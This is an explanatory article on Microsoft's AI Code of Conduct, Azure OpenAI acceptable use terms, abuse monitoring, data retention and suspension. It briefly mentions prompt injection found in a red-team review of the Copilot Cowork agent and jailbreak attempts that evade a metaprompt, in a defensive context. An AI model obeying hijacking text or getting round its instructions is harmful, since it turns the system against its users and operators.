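# Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct and the acceptable use rules for Azure OpenAI

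## How Microsoft's AI rules reach its customers

The Microsoft Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct is a set of rules for every business that uses Microsoft's AI services. One of those services is Azure OpenAI, which lets a business use models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. The code covers what customers must build into their applications and what they may not use the models for. It is part of the customer's contract, so a customer who breaks it can lose the service.

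A customer's software sends a model a request (the prompt), and the model returns an answer (the completion). Customers usually build this exchange into their own products, such as a bank's help desk or a tool that summarises medical notes. Azure OpenAI is now part of Microsoft Foundry (Azure AI Foundry until January 2026), a platform for building applications on AI models. Foundry also carries models from xAI, Meta, Mistral and other developers. Microsoft itself hosts and sells some of Foundry's models, including OpenAI's, and calls these "Foundry Models sold by Azure" (Azure Direct Models until June 2026).

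OpenAI or another developer trains the model, and Microsoft runs it and sells access to it. The business customer builds an application on it, and the customer's users, who may be employees or members of the public, type in the prompts. Microsoft's contract is with the business customer, and its rules reach the users through that customer.

### The layers of the contract

A customer who signs a licensing agreement with Microsoft also accepts the Product Terms, the company's standard licensing terms for business customers. One part of these terms, *For Online Services*, applies to all of Microsoft's cloud services. It contains the Acceptable Use Policy, a short list of forbidden uses that applies to email hosting as well as AI. It also contains a clause on the responsible use of AI, which (in the August 2026 text) makes the Code of Conduct binding by requiring customers to follow both the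 code and the Acceptable Use Policy. The code applies in addition to the Product Terms and uses their definitions.

The Acceptable Use Policy covers the customer's users, or "those that access an Online Service through Customer". Microsoft's terms for Azure let a customer open its application to outsiders but make the customer responsible for ensuring that they comply. If a visitor to a shop's website uses the shop's chatbot to generate spam, the shop is responsible to Microsoft.

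In July 2026 Microsoft softened its wording on who is responsible for the application itself. Until then, the customer was "solely responsible" for any application or AI agent it created with the help of Microsoft's templates and code samples. (An agent is software in which a model carries out a task over several steps, often by operating other programs.) The July text makes the customer "responsible for the design, development and use" of it. Microsoft called this a minor update for clarity. The licensing consultancy SAMexpert argued in the July edition of its *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) that dropping "solely" leaves more room to dispute where Microsoft's template ends and the customer's application begins. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), its log of edits to the Product Terms, lists a further change to the clause on 15 November 2026, concerning model output and third-party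 examples.

The last layer of rules is a page of extra terms that Microsoft keeps for models from particular developers. Anyone using xAI's Grok models must also follow xAI's acceptable use policy, which xAI can enforce directly. Meta bars military uses of its Llama models and requires companies whose products have more than 700 million monthly users to get its permission first. The terms for Black Forest Labs' image models impose the most on how customers run their own services. Customers must bind their users to an enforceable agreement, monitor them for abuse, and either filter the output for unlawful content or review it before distribution.

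These developer terms were part of the Product Terms from January 2026 until June, when Microsoft moved them to a separate documentation page. The June edition of *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), from the consultancy SAMexpert, points out that Microsoft can now change the terms without an entry in its monthly change log, so customers have to check the page for changes themselves.

The Product Terms and the code of conduct leave it unclear whether a customer must follow changes made to the code during its subscription. Under the Product Terms, the terms in force when a customer buys or renews a subscription "will not change during Customer's subscription", except for new features. Yet the code makes customers responsible for complying with "the most current Code of Conduct". If Microsoft published a stricter code in the third month of a company's one-year Azure commitment, the company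 could argue that it agreed to the code as it stood on the day of purchase. Microsoft could reply that the terms fixed only the duty to follow the code, whatever the code contains at the time. Microsoft's reading is probably stronger, since the Product Terms link to the code by web address, with no version number or date.

Many customers pay by consumption. Microsoft sets their subscription term equal to the billing period, so the current terms take effect at each renewal. The question of which version of the terms applies remains for customers who prepay or who make reservations, which can last up to three years.

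### From separate codes to one

Azure OpenAI used to have its own code of conduct. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, as it stood in November 2024, required customers to register, get approval, and tell Microsoft what they wanted to use the models for. Their applications could not "exceed the use case(s) you identified to Microsoft". The code also listed six duties for applications, all of which applied only "as appropriate for the application and circumstances".

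Version 1.0 of the current code, dated 26 February 2025, merged three codes: one for generative AI services, one for Microsoft's Face API (a facial recognition service) and one for its text-to-speech service. Version 2.0 followed on 1 April 2025. It adopted the Product Terms' definition of a Microsoft AI service and added a section on autonomous systems. Microsoft said it redesigned the code partly to align with new regulation, such as the EU's AI Act.

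Version 2.0 of the code appears to still be in force. In July 2025, the code's document history ended with that version, and Microsoft's change log for the twelve months to November 2026 lists no later one. But the log covers the Product Terms, so Microsoft could revise the code without recording the change there.

Version 2.0 requires more of customers than the 2024 list did. It adds duties on disclosure, data consents and security, and drops the general qualifier "as appropriate". But it no longer requires customers to declare a use case. By June 2026 Microsoft treated all Azure customers as eligible for the models it sells unless the service indicated otherwise, and permitted every use consistent with the Product Terms and the code. Some models and settings still need approval under a scheme called Limited Access.

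### Other developers' models, and OpenAI's own rules

Other companies license many of the models on Foundry directly to customers, and Microsoft classes these models as "Non-Microsoft Products". Until June 2026, according to SAMexpert, the code covered only Microsoft's own AI services and the models that Microsoft sold itself. On 1 June Microsoft announced that the code would apply to Non-Microsoft models too. SAMexpert found the operative wording in the 1 July terms, under which such models "will be deemed Microsoft AI Services" for the purposes of the code. A customer who picks one of these models is now subject to both the developer's licence, which covers the customer's rights in the model, and Microsoft's code, which covers the customer's conduct.

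OpenAI's usage policies probably do not also bind Azure customers. Microsoft's page of developer terms had no entry for OpenAI in June 2026, but it had one for Grok, which shows that Microsoft includes a developer's policy when it intends to apply it. Microsoft also states that it permits all uses consistent with the Product Terms and the code, which further prohibitions from OpenAI would contradict. At least one customer, the software company Optro, seems to read the terms this way. Its *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026) lists only Microsoft's two documents for Azure OpenAI, but lists OpenAI's usage policy for a service the company gets directly from OpenAI. Because all of this is inference, a customer with a borderline use would want the answer in writing.

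### The Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft's staff follow a separate internal policy, the Responsible AI Standard, which covers how the company develops and deploys AI. Customers are not party to it. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019 and published a revised one in 2022. It added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and over the next two years it added guidance on newer capabilities such as memory and agents.

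Microsoft rebuilt the Standard in the year to mid-2026. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), more than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, and the company tested the new version against more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers the models, platforms and applications that Microsoft makes. Its core requirements apply to everything at a given layer. The first is to "know" the technology, which means identifying the capabilities or uses that need further assessment. Additional scenario requirements apply in particular cases, such as agents or highly capable "frontier" models.

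The new Deployer Chapter applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application, whether for its own employees or on its public websites. It sets four objectives for teams: assess the application, deploy it in a trustworthy way, detect and respond to issues, and inform users. A business building on Azure OpenAI partly fits both chapters, since it develops its own application but uses a model and platform it did not make.

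Some projects also need a "Sensitive Use" review by specialists in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. A project needs this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. One of Microsoft's examples is a system that prioritises access to healthcare.

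One example is the review of Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems, to identify the main risks. These included "prompt injection", in which text hidden in a web page or document hijacks the agent. The product team then tested Cowork for those risks. It also made the agent ask for approval before sending or changing anything the user had not already authorised. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

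From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 of the about 1,900 Sensitive Use cases it has taken on since 2019. It also carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. These counts do not show how many projects the reviewers stopped or changed.

### What customers must do

The code gives customers eight duties for every application they build with Microsoft's AI services. They must look for fraudulent behaviour by users, both when people open accounts and afterwards. They need strong technical controls on the application's inputs and outputs, so that people cannot easily use it for other purposes. They must disclose which output, decisions and actions come from AI, clearly enough that nobody is likely to mistake the output for a real person or an authentic recording. They must test the application thoroughly and continuously, under "appropriate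 human oversight". They must also give users a way to report problems and a reasonable response when they do.

The sixth duty is to add any further safeguards the customer's scenario calls for. The seventh is to give the legal notices and obtain the consents that both the customer and Microsoft need to process people's data. The eighth covers security, including strong user authentication.

Additional requirements apply when a customer builds a system that can make decisions and act with little or no human intervention. People must be able to monitor the system, spot anomalies and step in, especially when an action is sensitive or irreversible. The customer must also have controls that warn of failures and remedy them, and must document what the system can do on its own and how it reaches its decisions.

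Microsoft does not state in the code which part of the Standard any of these duties comes from, so every match in the table below is an inference from the 2026 description of the Standard.

| Customer's duty under the code | Nearest counterpart in the Standard (all inferred) | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Detect fraudulent users | Detect and respond to issues: monitoring after launch | Loose |
| Control inputs and outputs | Deploy in a trustworthy way: mitigate foreseeable misuse | Close |
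| Disclose AI output | Inform users; assess how the application marks AI content | Partial |
| Test continuously, with human oversight | Deploy in a trustworthy way: evaluate risks, train overseers | Close |
| Provide feedback channels | Detect and respond to issues: user feedback | Close |
| Add safeguards for the scenario | Scenario requirements | Close in form |
| Obtain data notices and consents | None among the four deployer objectives | None |
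| Secure the application | Microsoft's separate rules for secure software development | Indirect |
| Autonomous systems: monitor and intervene | Deploy in a trustworthy way: operators watch for anomalies and can halt the system | Very close |
| Autonomous systems: warn of and remedy failures | Detect and respond to issues: incident response plan | Close |
| Autonomous systems: document and explain | Inform users; record uses and limits in an internal registry | Close |

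The code and the Standard use nearly the same wording on monitoring. Customers must be able to monitor an autonomous system, "detect anomalies, and intervene when appropriate", while Microsoft's own operators get guidance on "detecting anomalies, and intervening when necessary". The dates suggest that Microsoft did not copy its internal rule into the contract, at least not from the Deployer Chapter, because version 2.0 of the code came out in April 2025, before Microsoft had rebuilt the Standard. Both texts may draw on regulation, since Microsoft was considering the law when it drafted them.

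### Who checks

A fair amount of the Standard's substance has an equivalent in the code, but most of the procedure around it does not. Inside Microsoft, a team answers questions about its project, and the answers determine which requirements apply. For high-impact work, specialists also look at the evidence before release. A customer must meet the code "in good faith", but the code sets no thresholds for words like "strong", "appropriate" and "reasonable", so the customer initially decides what they mean. The code also does not require customers to send Microsoft their test results.

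The gap is clearest in high-stakes uses. Under the code, customers may not let an application make decisions without appropriate human oversight if it could seriously affect a person's legal position, life opportunities or human rights, or cause physical or psychological harm. This restriction closely follows the Sensitive Use criteria, which trigger a review for Microsoft's own teams, but customers police their own compliance with it.

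Microsoft reviews some customers' projects. Nearly 30% of the Sensitive Use cases in the year to June 2026, or roughly 130, were custom solutions that Microsoft teams were building for customers. About a fifth of these were in healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth in financial services. A system that ranks patients for treatment should therefore get a Sensitive Use review if a hospital hires Microsoft to build it, but Microsoft describes no equivalent step for when the hospital's own engineers build it on Azure OpenAI.

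Microsoft expects customers to set up their own AI governance, with usage policies, review processes and staff training. It supplies testing software, documentation and courses to help them. One of its tools, ASSERT, turns a written policy for an agent into tests that the customer can run before launch and repeat afterwards. These resources can make a careful customer's work much easier, but customers don't have to use them.

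Microsoft checks customers' use of the models once an application is running. Since May 2026 the Product Terms have provided for automated classifiers, programs that sort content by type, to detect violations of the Acceptable Use Policy and the code. These classifiers can pick out forbidden requests but are much less suited to checking whether customers meet the eight duties. Most of the duties concern things that don't appear in the traffic between the application and the model, such as whether anyone reads users' complaints or whether the person overseeing an automated decision has the time and authority to overturn it.

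## What customers may not do with the services

Microsoft's prohibitions come from its Acceptable Use Policy and its code of conduct. The policy mainly protects Microsoft's online services and other people's systems. The code adds 21 restrictions on how customers use AI, plus rules on content.

### The Acceptable Use Policy

In the August 2026 text, Microsoft forbids customers and their users from breaking the law, violating other people's rights, sending spam, distributing malware or mining cryptocurrency. They also may not try to break into or disrupt any device, account or network. This ban includes deliberately evading the restrictions in a "metaprompt", the standing instructions that govern how a model answers, for example by tricking a chatbot into ignoring them.

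Several items protect the technology. Customers may not scrape data from a service, reverse engineer it, get around its usage limits or use it "to replicate product functionality". They may not extract a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model. Under a separate clause, customers may not use a model's output to train a substantially similar product. As an exception, the Azure terms of September 2026 let customers use output from Foundry Models sold by Azure to fine-tune (further train) certain other models.

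Microsoft last edited the policy on 15 June 2026, "for clarity". The Microsoft change log shows no further edit up to 15 November.

### Uses where a failure could kill

The Acceptable Use Policy also forbids using a service where its failure could cause death, serious injury or severe damage, unless the customer follows the High-Risk Use clause. That clause requires the customer to design the application so that people, property and the environment stay reasonably safe if the service stops working or makes an error. For example, a chemical plant could use a model to sort its alarms, but it would need shut-off systems that still work when the model is down or wrong.

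Customers must also defend Microsoft if someone sues over a high-risk use, and cover its damages and legal fees, even if the claim is that Microsoft designed the service negligently. The contract's usual limits on liability do not apply to this obligation. A hospital that used a model to set drug doses could therefore have to pay for Microsoft's mistake as well as its own. Microsoft also states that its services are not medical devices or a substitute for professional judgement, and makes the customer responsible for patient warnings and consents. The change log lists no edit to the High-Risk Use clause in the year to 15 November 2026.

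### The 21 restrictions

Most of the code's 21 restrictions address damage that an AI system can do while working as its owner intended, whereas the High-Risk Use clause deals with failures. Four of the restrictions are general. Customers may not use the services in ways that conflict with the code, that "can inflict harm", or that affect people in ways the law prohibits. They also may not generate, interact with or make money from prohibited content. The other 17 restrictions cover particular practices.

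Customers may not use the services to make consequential decisions, including decisions about people's finances and jobs, without appropriate human oversight. A bank can use a model to help decide who gets a loan if a person properly oversees the decisions. Adding a human reviewer does not make most of the other restricted uses acceptable.

Customers may not deceive people, for instance through false advertising, or manipulate them harmfully with signals too faint to notice. They also may not exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort that person's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm.

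Customers may not use the services for social scoring or "predictive profiling" that leads to unfair or unfavourable treatment, or to assess someone's risk of committing crimes from their profile or personality alone. They may use the services to support a human assessment of a suspect when objective, verifiable facts already link that person to a crime.

Biometrics and surveillance take up the largest share of the list. Customers may not use biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation, or build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately. They may not infer emotions from faces, movements or speech patterns. They also may not track people unlawfully or identify them in real time without their valid consent.

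Customers also may not infer people's sensitive attributes, such as gender, nationality or exact age, though they may estimate an age range or detect a smile. In the 2024 code for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft limited this rule to images and videos. Version 2.0 has no such limit, so as written the rule also covers inferring someone's religion from their emails.

The restriction on identifying people by face or voice is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own products. It applies to everyone except customers approved for modified content filtering or abuse monitoring. Suppose a bank uses Microsoft's Face API to match account holders to their passport photos, with their consent. Under a literal reading of the code, the bank breaks it unless it has one of these approvals, which concern filtering and monitoring rather than identification. This is probably an accident of merging three codes into one.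 Microsoft's older *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* allowed approved customers to identify people who had consented, and Microsoft still anticipates in its Azure terms that customers will build biometric data into systems for personal identification.

The rules for police are stricter. Microsoft bans all facial recognition by or for state and local police departments in the United States, so a contractor working for a sheriff's office is covered. The Azure terms contain a separate ban covering any "police department in the United States", and Microsoft can suspend a violator immediately. Neither ban mentions federal agencies such as the FBI, but the general limits on identification and tracking still apply to them. Microsoft also bars police anywhere in the world from using live facial recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

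Customers may not impersonate anyone without explicit consent, and may not simulate the voice or image of a politician or government official even with consent. A mayor, for example, could not use the services to have a synthetic version of her own voice read council notices in ten languages. Customers who let the public create synthetic voices must make each user record a newly generated script, which makes it harder to clone someone's voice from an old recording. Customers also may not detect the digital marks that identify AI-made content in order to remove them.

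The code forbids erotic and romantic chatbots, chatbots that imitate a specific person without consent, and services that let users build their own chatbots without oversight. The 2024 code also banned chatbots "used for companionship purposes". Microsoft dropped that phrase from version 2.0, so the code no longer explicitly bans platonic companion chatbots.

### Rules on content

The content rules cover sexual exploitation of children, grooming, intimate material without consent, the sale of sex, and human trafficking. They also cover sexually explicit material generally, suicide and self-injury, gore, terrorism, threats, hate speech and harassment, harmful disinformation, and malware used in unlawful attacks. These rules apply to both prompts and completions, even if a customer changes the filter settings. Customers must also have the rights to any material they submit or publish.

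Microsoft bans some uses because of what the customer is doing, and some content because of the material itself. A polite letter about an unpaid bill is harmless text, but sending thousands of them about debts that don't exist is a forbidden use. A sex scene in a novel for adults may harm nobody, but Microsoft prohibits it whatever the novelist's purpose. The difference affects enforcement, because Microsoft can see a sex scene in the completion but would have to know something about the customer's business to tell that the debts were invented.

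The distinction is less clear for some categories. For instance, the malware rule covers material that supports "unlawful active attacks", so a security team analysing a virus to block it probably does not break the rule.

### Comparison with the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists prohibited AI practices. The original eight prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025 and are reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 amendment that added two more. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

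| Practice | Article 5 of the Act | Microsoft's code, version 2.0 | Code compared with Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that aim to distort behaviour, or do so, and risk significant harm | Deception, or subliminal techniques intended to manipulate people harmfully | Different |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Age, disability, or social or economic situation | The same | Near copy |
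| Intimate material without consent | Realistic images, video, audio or similar of an identifiable person | Any content, including written descriptions | Wider |
| Child sexual abuse material | Material as EU law defines it, with some legal defences | Any content that describes or promotes abuse, even if lawful | Wider |
| Social scoring | Scores that lead to unjustified treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated context | Scoring or profiling that leads to unfavourable treatment | Wider |
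| Crime prediction | Based only on profiling or personality | The same | Near copy |
| Facial recognition databases | Built by untargeted scraping | The same | Near copy |
| Emotion inference | At work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Everywhere, with no such exception | Wider |
| Biometric categorisation | To infer race, politics, religion and similar traits | The same | Near copy |
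| Live identification by police | In public spaces, with exceptions for some serious cases | Any live identification without consent, by anyone | Wider |

Microsoft very likely took some of this wording from the EU AI Act. The 2024 code for Azure OpenAI had no rule on crime prediction or on scraping faces. Rules on both appeared in the rewritten code within two months of the Act's prohibitions taking effect, in almost the same words. As a result, a customer in Texas that does no business in Europe has agreed by contract to follow several provisions of EU law.

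The difference on emotion inference matters most for ordinary businesses. Article 5 forbids the practice only in work and education. The law firm VdA notes that businesses using emotion recognition have had transparency duties since 2 August 2026. A phone company could therefore gauge how angry its callers are from their voices if it met those duties and the rest of the law, but not with Microsoft's services. An employer relying on the Act's exception for medical or safety reasons could not use Microsoft's services for this either.

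The code's rule on subliminal techniques requires intent, while the Act also covers systems that distort people's behaviour unintentionally. This makes little practical difference in Europe, because a customer who breaks the law also breaches both the code and the Acceptable Use Policy.

Under the two new prohibitions, a business that uses an AI system breaks the Act only if it sets out to make the forbidden material, whereas Microsoft's rules on intimate material and child sexual abuse material contain no test of intent. The Act is stricter on whoever puts the system on the market, which could be a customer selling an image generator built on Azure. If the generator could foreseeably produce such material, the seller needs adequate safeguards. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) mentions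 usage restrictions, filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards, so a contractual ban like Microsoft's could form part of the seller's defence.

The table can't be used to determine whether a particular product is legal. Article 5 calls for a case-by-case assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's guidelines on that article are not binding.

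### A tool that scores job interviews

Suppose a company uses Azure OpenAI to build a tool that analyses recorded video interviews, scores the candidates and ranks them for a recruiter.

The tool may not rate how enthusiastic or nervous candidates feel from their faces or voices, estimate their exact age, work out their nationality from their accent, or reject anyone without appropriate human oversight. Using facial recognition to check that the same person attended every interview would require Microsoft's approval, at least on a literal reading.

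The tool can transcribe the interviews, summarise the answers and compare them with the requirements of the job. It can also suggest a score, as long as a recruiter has a real chance to disagree with it. Under the duties described earlier, the company would still have to tell candidates about the AI and obtain any consents the law requires.

A score for "confidence" is harder to classify, since confidence could be a feeling or a skill. Measuring how fast or fluently someone speaks uses speech patterns but doesn't necessarily infer an emotion. If the tool looks for enthusiasm only in the written transcript, whether the code allows this depends on whether word choice is a "behavioral characteristic", a term Microsoft does not define.

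The amount of human oversight is also uncertain. If 400 people apply and the recruiter watches only the 20 highest-scoring interviews, the tool has in effect rejected the other 380. A cautious company would have someone check a sample of the low scores and would let candidates challenge the result.

Microsoft probably means the rule on predictive profiling to stop unfair profiling, but the rule's word "unfavorable" covers more than that. A tool that predicts how well people will do a job leads to unfavorable treatment for those with low scores, so the rule could be read as banning the tool entirely. That reading is hard to reconcile with the separate rule that allows employment decisions with human oversight.

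### Are the rules too broad?

The ban on using the services in any manner that "can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society" is very hard to follow as written, because almost any useful product can harm someone. For example, an accurate news story or a competitor's better software can damage a company. Article 5 is more precise because its bans on manipulation and exploitation apply only when the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

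In Microsoft's defence, no list can anticipate every abuse, and the more specific restrictions give customers a good idea of what worries the company. Customers also only have to follow the code "in good faith". The August 2026 Product Terms add some protection by requiring Microsoft to have a "reasonable basis" to believe a customer has broken the rules before it limits access on that ground. But customers still can't know from this how much harm is too much. The clause helps Microsoft stop abuses it hadn't thought of more than it helps customers decide what to build.

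The content rules cover material that "describes" child sexual exploitation or suicide, and material that "depicts an act of terrorism". The code has no exception for journalism, education or research. Taken literally, the rules would stop a newspaper from using a model to summarise a terrorism trial, a historian from using one to translate testimony about a massacre, and a child-protection charity from using one to sort reports of abuse.

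In the introduction to the content rules, Microsoft prohibits handling content "in ways that can inflict harm", which a customer could sensibly read as allowing responsible reporting. However, the individual rules don't repeat this condition, and the one on child exploitation applies "whether or not prohibited by law".

The code does contain an exception for safety work. Customers may provide, generate, classify, collect and filter otherwise forbidden content for three purposes:

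- to evaluate, train and improve safety systems for their own use, as far as the Product Terms allow
- to test Microsoft's generative AI services, within the company's rules for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses)
- to fine-tune models that prevent people from generating forbidden content

Customers may use any resulting harmful content only for internal evaluation and reporting. They remain responsible for following the law on storing, destroying and reporting it, and the exception does not protect them legally if they create illegal images. Customers may also send harmful material to Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, when they use the service as intended.

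The exception would let the charity train a filter that spots grooming messages on its own helpline. It probably would not let the charity use a general model to summarise abuse reports for its caseworkers, unless that counts as a safety system. It does not help the newspaper or the historian, and it does not mention police work. The EU's new ban on child sexual abuse material allows criminal investigations and safety testing where national law permits them, according to the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union. A police force investigating such material could therefore comply with the Act and still breach Microsoft's code.

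## How Microsoft detects abuse, what it stores and how it acts

Microsoft runs two checks on the traffic between a customer's application and a model. Guardrails (formerly called content filters) classify each prompt and completion as the service processes it, and can block either. Abuse monitoring looks for patterns in a customer's use which suggest that someone keeps breaking the rules, such as an application that has received hundreds of violent messages in a week.

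### What happens to a flagged prompt

Suppose a visitor asks the Azure OpenAI chatbot on a travel agency's website to write a threatening letter to a neighbour. Microsoft's July 2025 documentation describes the steps that follow.

A classifier labels the request as violent and gives it a severity level, and the guardrail may block it immediately. The label also feeds into abuse monitoring, where algorithms score the agency's overall pattern of use. The score depends on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the behaviour looks intentional, and the trend and its urgency. One threatening letter would probably have little effect on the score. If the visitor comes back every evening with new tricks for making the chatbot ignore its instructions ("jailbreaks"), the score is likely to be high, because repeated attempts suggest intent. Microsoft scores the customer's traffic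 as a whole, so one persistent visitor can raise the agency's score. The documentation does not give the threshold or the weight of each factor.

Microsoft may then take a sample of the flagged prompts and completions for review. By default, an AI model reviews the sample, so no Microsoft employee has read the letter at this point. The model checks whether the earlier analysis was right and helps decide what Microsoft should do.

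A Microsoft employee may read the flagged content if the automated result is too uncertain in a complex case, or if automated review is unavailable. The reviewer follows predefined guidelines and confirms or corrects the system's finding. For example, a reviewer might see that a series of "threats" came from a publisher's tool for editing thrillers. Microsoft skips human review for customers it has approved for modified abuse monitoring, and warns that detection may then be less accurate.

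Microsoft emails the customer once confirmed abuse crosses its threshold. The customer typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem and to prevent it from happening again. If the customer does nothing, Microsoft may suspend or end its access to Azure OpenAI. Microsoft may also do so when the abuse is severe or recurring, and in those cases it doesn't promise a chance to explain.

To fix the problem, the agency has to work out which visitor caused it. Microsoft offers a report that lists potentially abusive users, but the report relies on user information the customer sends with each request. An agency that sends none will have to search its own records.

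### What Microsoft stores, and who can read it

The table shows what Microsoft keeps at each stage, based mainly on its data privacy page for Azure-sold models as it stood in May 2026.

| Data | What Microsoft stores | Where | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content checked by guardrails | Nothing for filtering purposes | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Content in automated review | Nothing for that review | Not applicable | Not applicable |
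| Content held for human review | Prompts and completions | A separate store in the customer's chosen geography | No period given |
| Content saved by optional features | Message history, uploaded files or saved completions | The customer's own Foundry resource | The customer can delete it at any time |

Microsoft keeps a separate human-review store in each geography where it offers the models. Within each store, it separates customers' data by the ID of the Foundry resource that handled each request. This separation is "logical", meaning that software keeps the data apart, possibly on shared machines.

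A customer's choice of geography restricts where Microsoft stores data more tightly than where it processes it. Under a "Global" deployment, Microsoft may process a prompt in any geography where it runs the model. It could therefore process a French company's prompts in the United States, but any copy it holds for human review stays in the geography the company chose.

Authorised Microsoft employees review individual requests, which they retrieve by ID on secured workstations after a team manager approves their access. They can read content only if the system has flagged it or it is part of a potentially abusive pattern. For models deployed in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the reviewers are located there too. Microsoft makes no similar commitment for other regions on its privacy page, so a reviewer in another country could review a prompt stored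 in Japan.

Preview (pre-release) features can follow different rules, so the table may not apply to them. Under its preview terms, Microsoft reserves the right to store customer data and output to monitor for abuse, and its employees can review whatever triggered its automated systems unless the feature's documentation rules this out.

### The 30-day limit

In September 2024, Microsoft's privacy page included a sentence stating that Azure OpenAI stored "all prompts and generated content" for up to 30 days for abuse monitoring. Simon (2025) quoted it from an archived copy in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a post on Microsoft's question-and-answer site. The sentence was gone by February 2025, and Simon asked whether the limit still applied. A Microsoft employee replied that it did.

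The official page still gave no figure in May 2026, and its change log, which then ended at 3 October 2025, had no entry for the deletion. The evidence for the 30-day limit is therefore a forum answer nearly two years old. It may well still be accurate, but a company that must state a retention period in its privacy notice can't take one from Microsoft's page.

It is also unclear how much Microsoft stores. The old sentence covered everything, whereas the current page describes a sample that Microsoft may select after detecting signs of abuse. A post on Microsoft's community blog also says the system captures a sample when it flags a potential violation. If so, most customers' prompts never enter the human-review store. Yet the privacy page also limits reviewers to flagged content and suspicious patterns, and that limit would do little if the store held only such material.

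The change is probably related to AI review, which Microsoft added to the page in November 2024. If a model can check a prompt without storing it, Microsoft has less reason to keep every prompt for possible human review. But Microsoft has not said this is why it removed the sentence.

### Data kept by optional features, and training

Some features store data because the customer wants them to. The Responses API, an interface for building applications, saves message history so a model can continue a conversation. Batch processing holds an uploaded file of requests until Microsoft has spare capacity to run them. Stored completions, a preview feature, saves prompts and their completions, which the customer can use to evaluate or fine-tune a model.

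Microsoft encrypts this data and keeps it in the customer's own resource. The customer can add its own encryption key. Some preview features do not support all of these protections. If the travel agency's chatbot uses the Responses API to remember conversations, their history stays in the agency's resource whether or not anything in them was suspicious, and the agency can delete it. Microsoft does not describe a way for customers to delete data from the human-review store, so deleting a conversation presumably leaves any copy there.

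Storing this data does not give Microsoft permission to train models on it. In the Product Terms, Microsoft promises not to train generative AI foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) on customer data except on the customer's documented instructions. On the privacy page, Microsoft also rules out using prompts and completions to improve any Microsoft or third-party product without explicit permission, and states that OpenAI and the other model developers cannot access them. When a customer fine-tunes a model on its own data, only that customer can use the resulting model.

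### The grounds for suspension

Different parts of the contract describe Microsoft's right to restrict customers in different ways. The Product Terms' responsible AI clause (August 2026 text) requires Microsoft to have a "reasonable basis" before limiting access, which can come from the customer's use of the service or from what the customer does with a model's output. A hotel that used Azure to generate fake guest reviews could therefore lose access for posting them on a travel site, even though the posting happened outside Azure.

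The Acceptable Use Policy allows Microsoft to suspend a service for a violation "only to the extent reasonably necessary". Microsoft must also give reasonable notice, unless it believes it has to act immediately.

The code has no such limits. Customers that Microsoft deems to have violated the code or the Product Terms may lose access "at Microsoft's sole discretion".

The differences could matter to a company that builds a romantic chatbot, which the code forbids but the Acceptable Use Policy doesn't mention. Microsoft's promises to give notice and act proportionately appear in the policy, so it could argue that they don't cover a breach of the code alone. The company could still demand a reasonable basis for the decision. Microsoft might answer that the responsible AI clause applies "without limiting its other remedies", and that the discretion it has under the code is one of those remedies.

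Microsoft probably needs a reasonable basis for believing that a customer broke the rules, but can then choose the penalty. This reading best reconciles the texts, because otherwise the reasonable-basis test would mean very little. The monitoring documentation says customers "typically" get a chance to explain or fix a problem, which is more a description of normal practice than a right.

On 1 May 2026, Microsoft added wording on automated classifiers to the responsible AI clause. For Azure OpenAI, this mostly put an existing practice into the contract, since Microsoft had described AI review in its documentation since 2024. But the wording applies to all Microsoft AI services and also covers "other automated evaluation systems". It doesn't mention human review or storage, so customers still have to check the documentation for those.

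### Accounts blocked for "unusual behavior"

The Product Terms, monitoring documentation and privacy page don't include the number of Azure OpenAI customers Microsoft has flagged, warned or suspended. The *Content detection* page on Microsoft's moderation site, which links to transparency reports, describes image scanning on consumer services. The evidence on Azure OpenAI enforcement therefore comes from individual cases.

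Two customers described similar blocks in May 2026. In *Azure AI Foundry*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Le (2026) reported being unable to deploy any model for several days after running a small batch of requests. Le was using free startup credits and did not want to pay for a support plan. After hearing from the product team, a moderator on Microsoft's external staff replied that the abuse detection system had blocked the resource. The moderator called this an intentional safety action and listed possible triggers, including repeated requests and high-frequency calls. The moderator added that changing the settings would not help and that Le would have to appeal and explain what the requests were for.

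The other customer, Bharat Dharma Academy Limited, was an Australian charity that publishes Hindu educational material. It wrote in *Azure AI Foundry HTTP 403 "unusual behavior" block on Elevate-grant resource* (2026) that its resource had been blocked for more than 24 hours. The charity suspected it had triggered the system by using one access key from both Virginia and Sydney, and by sending bursts of test calls after long quiet periods.

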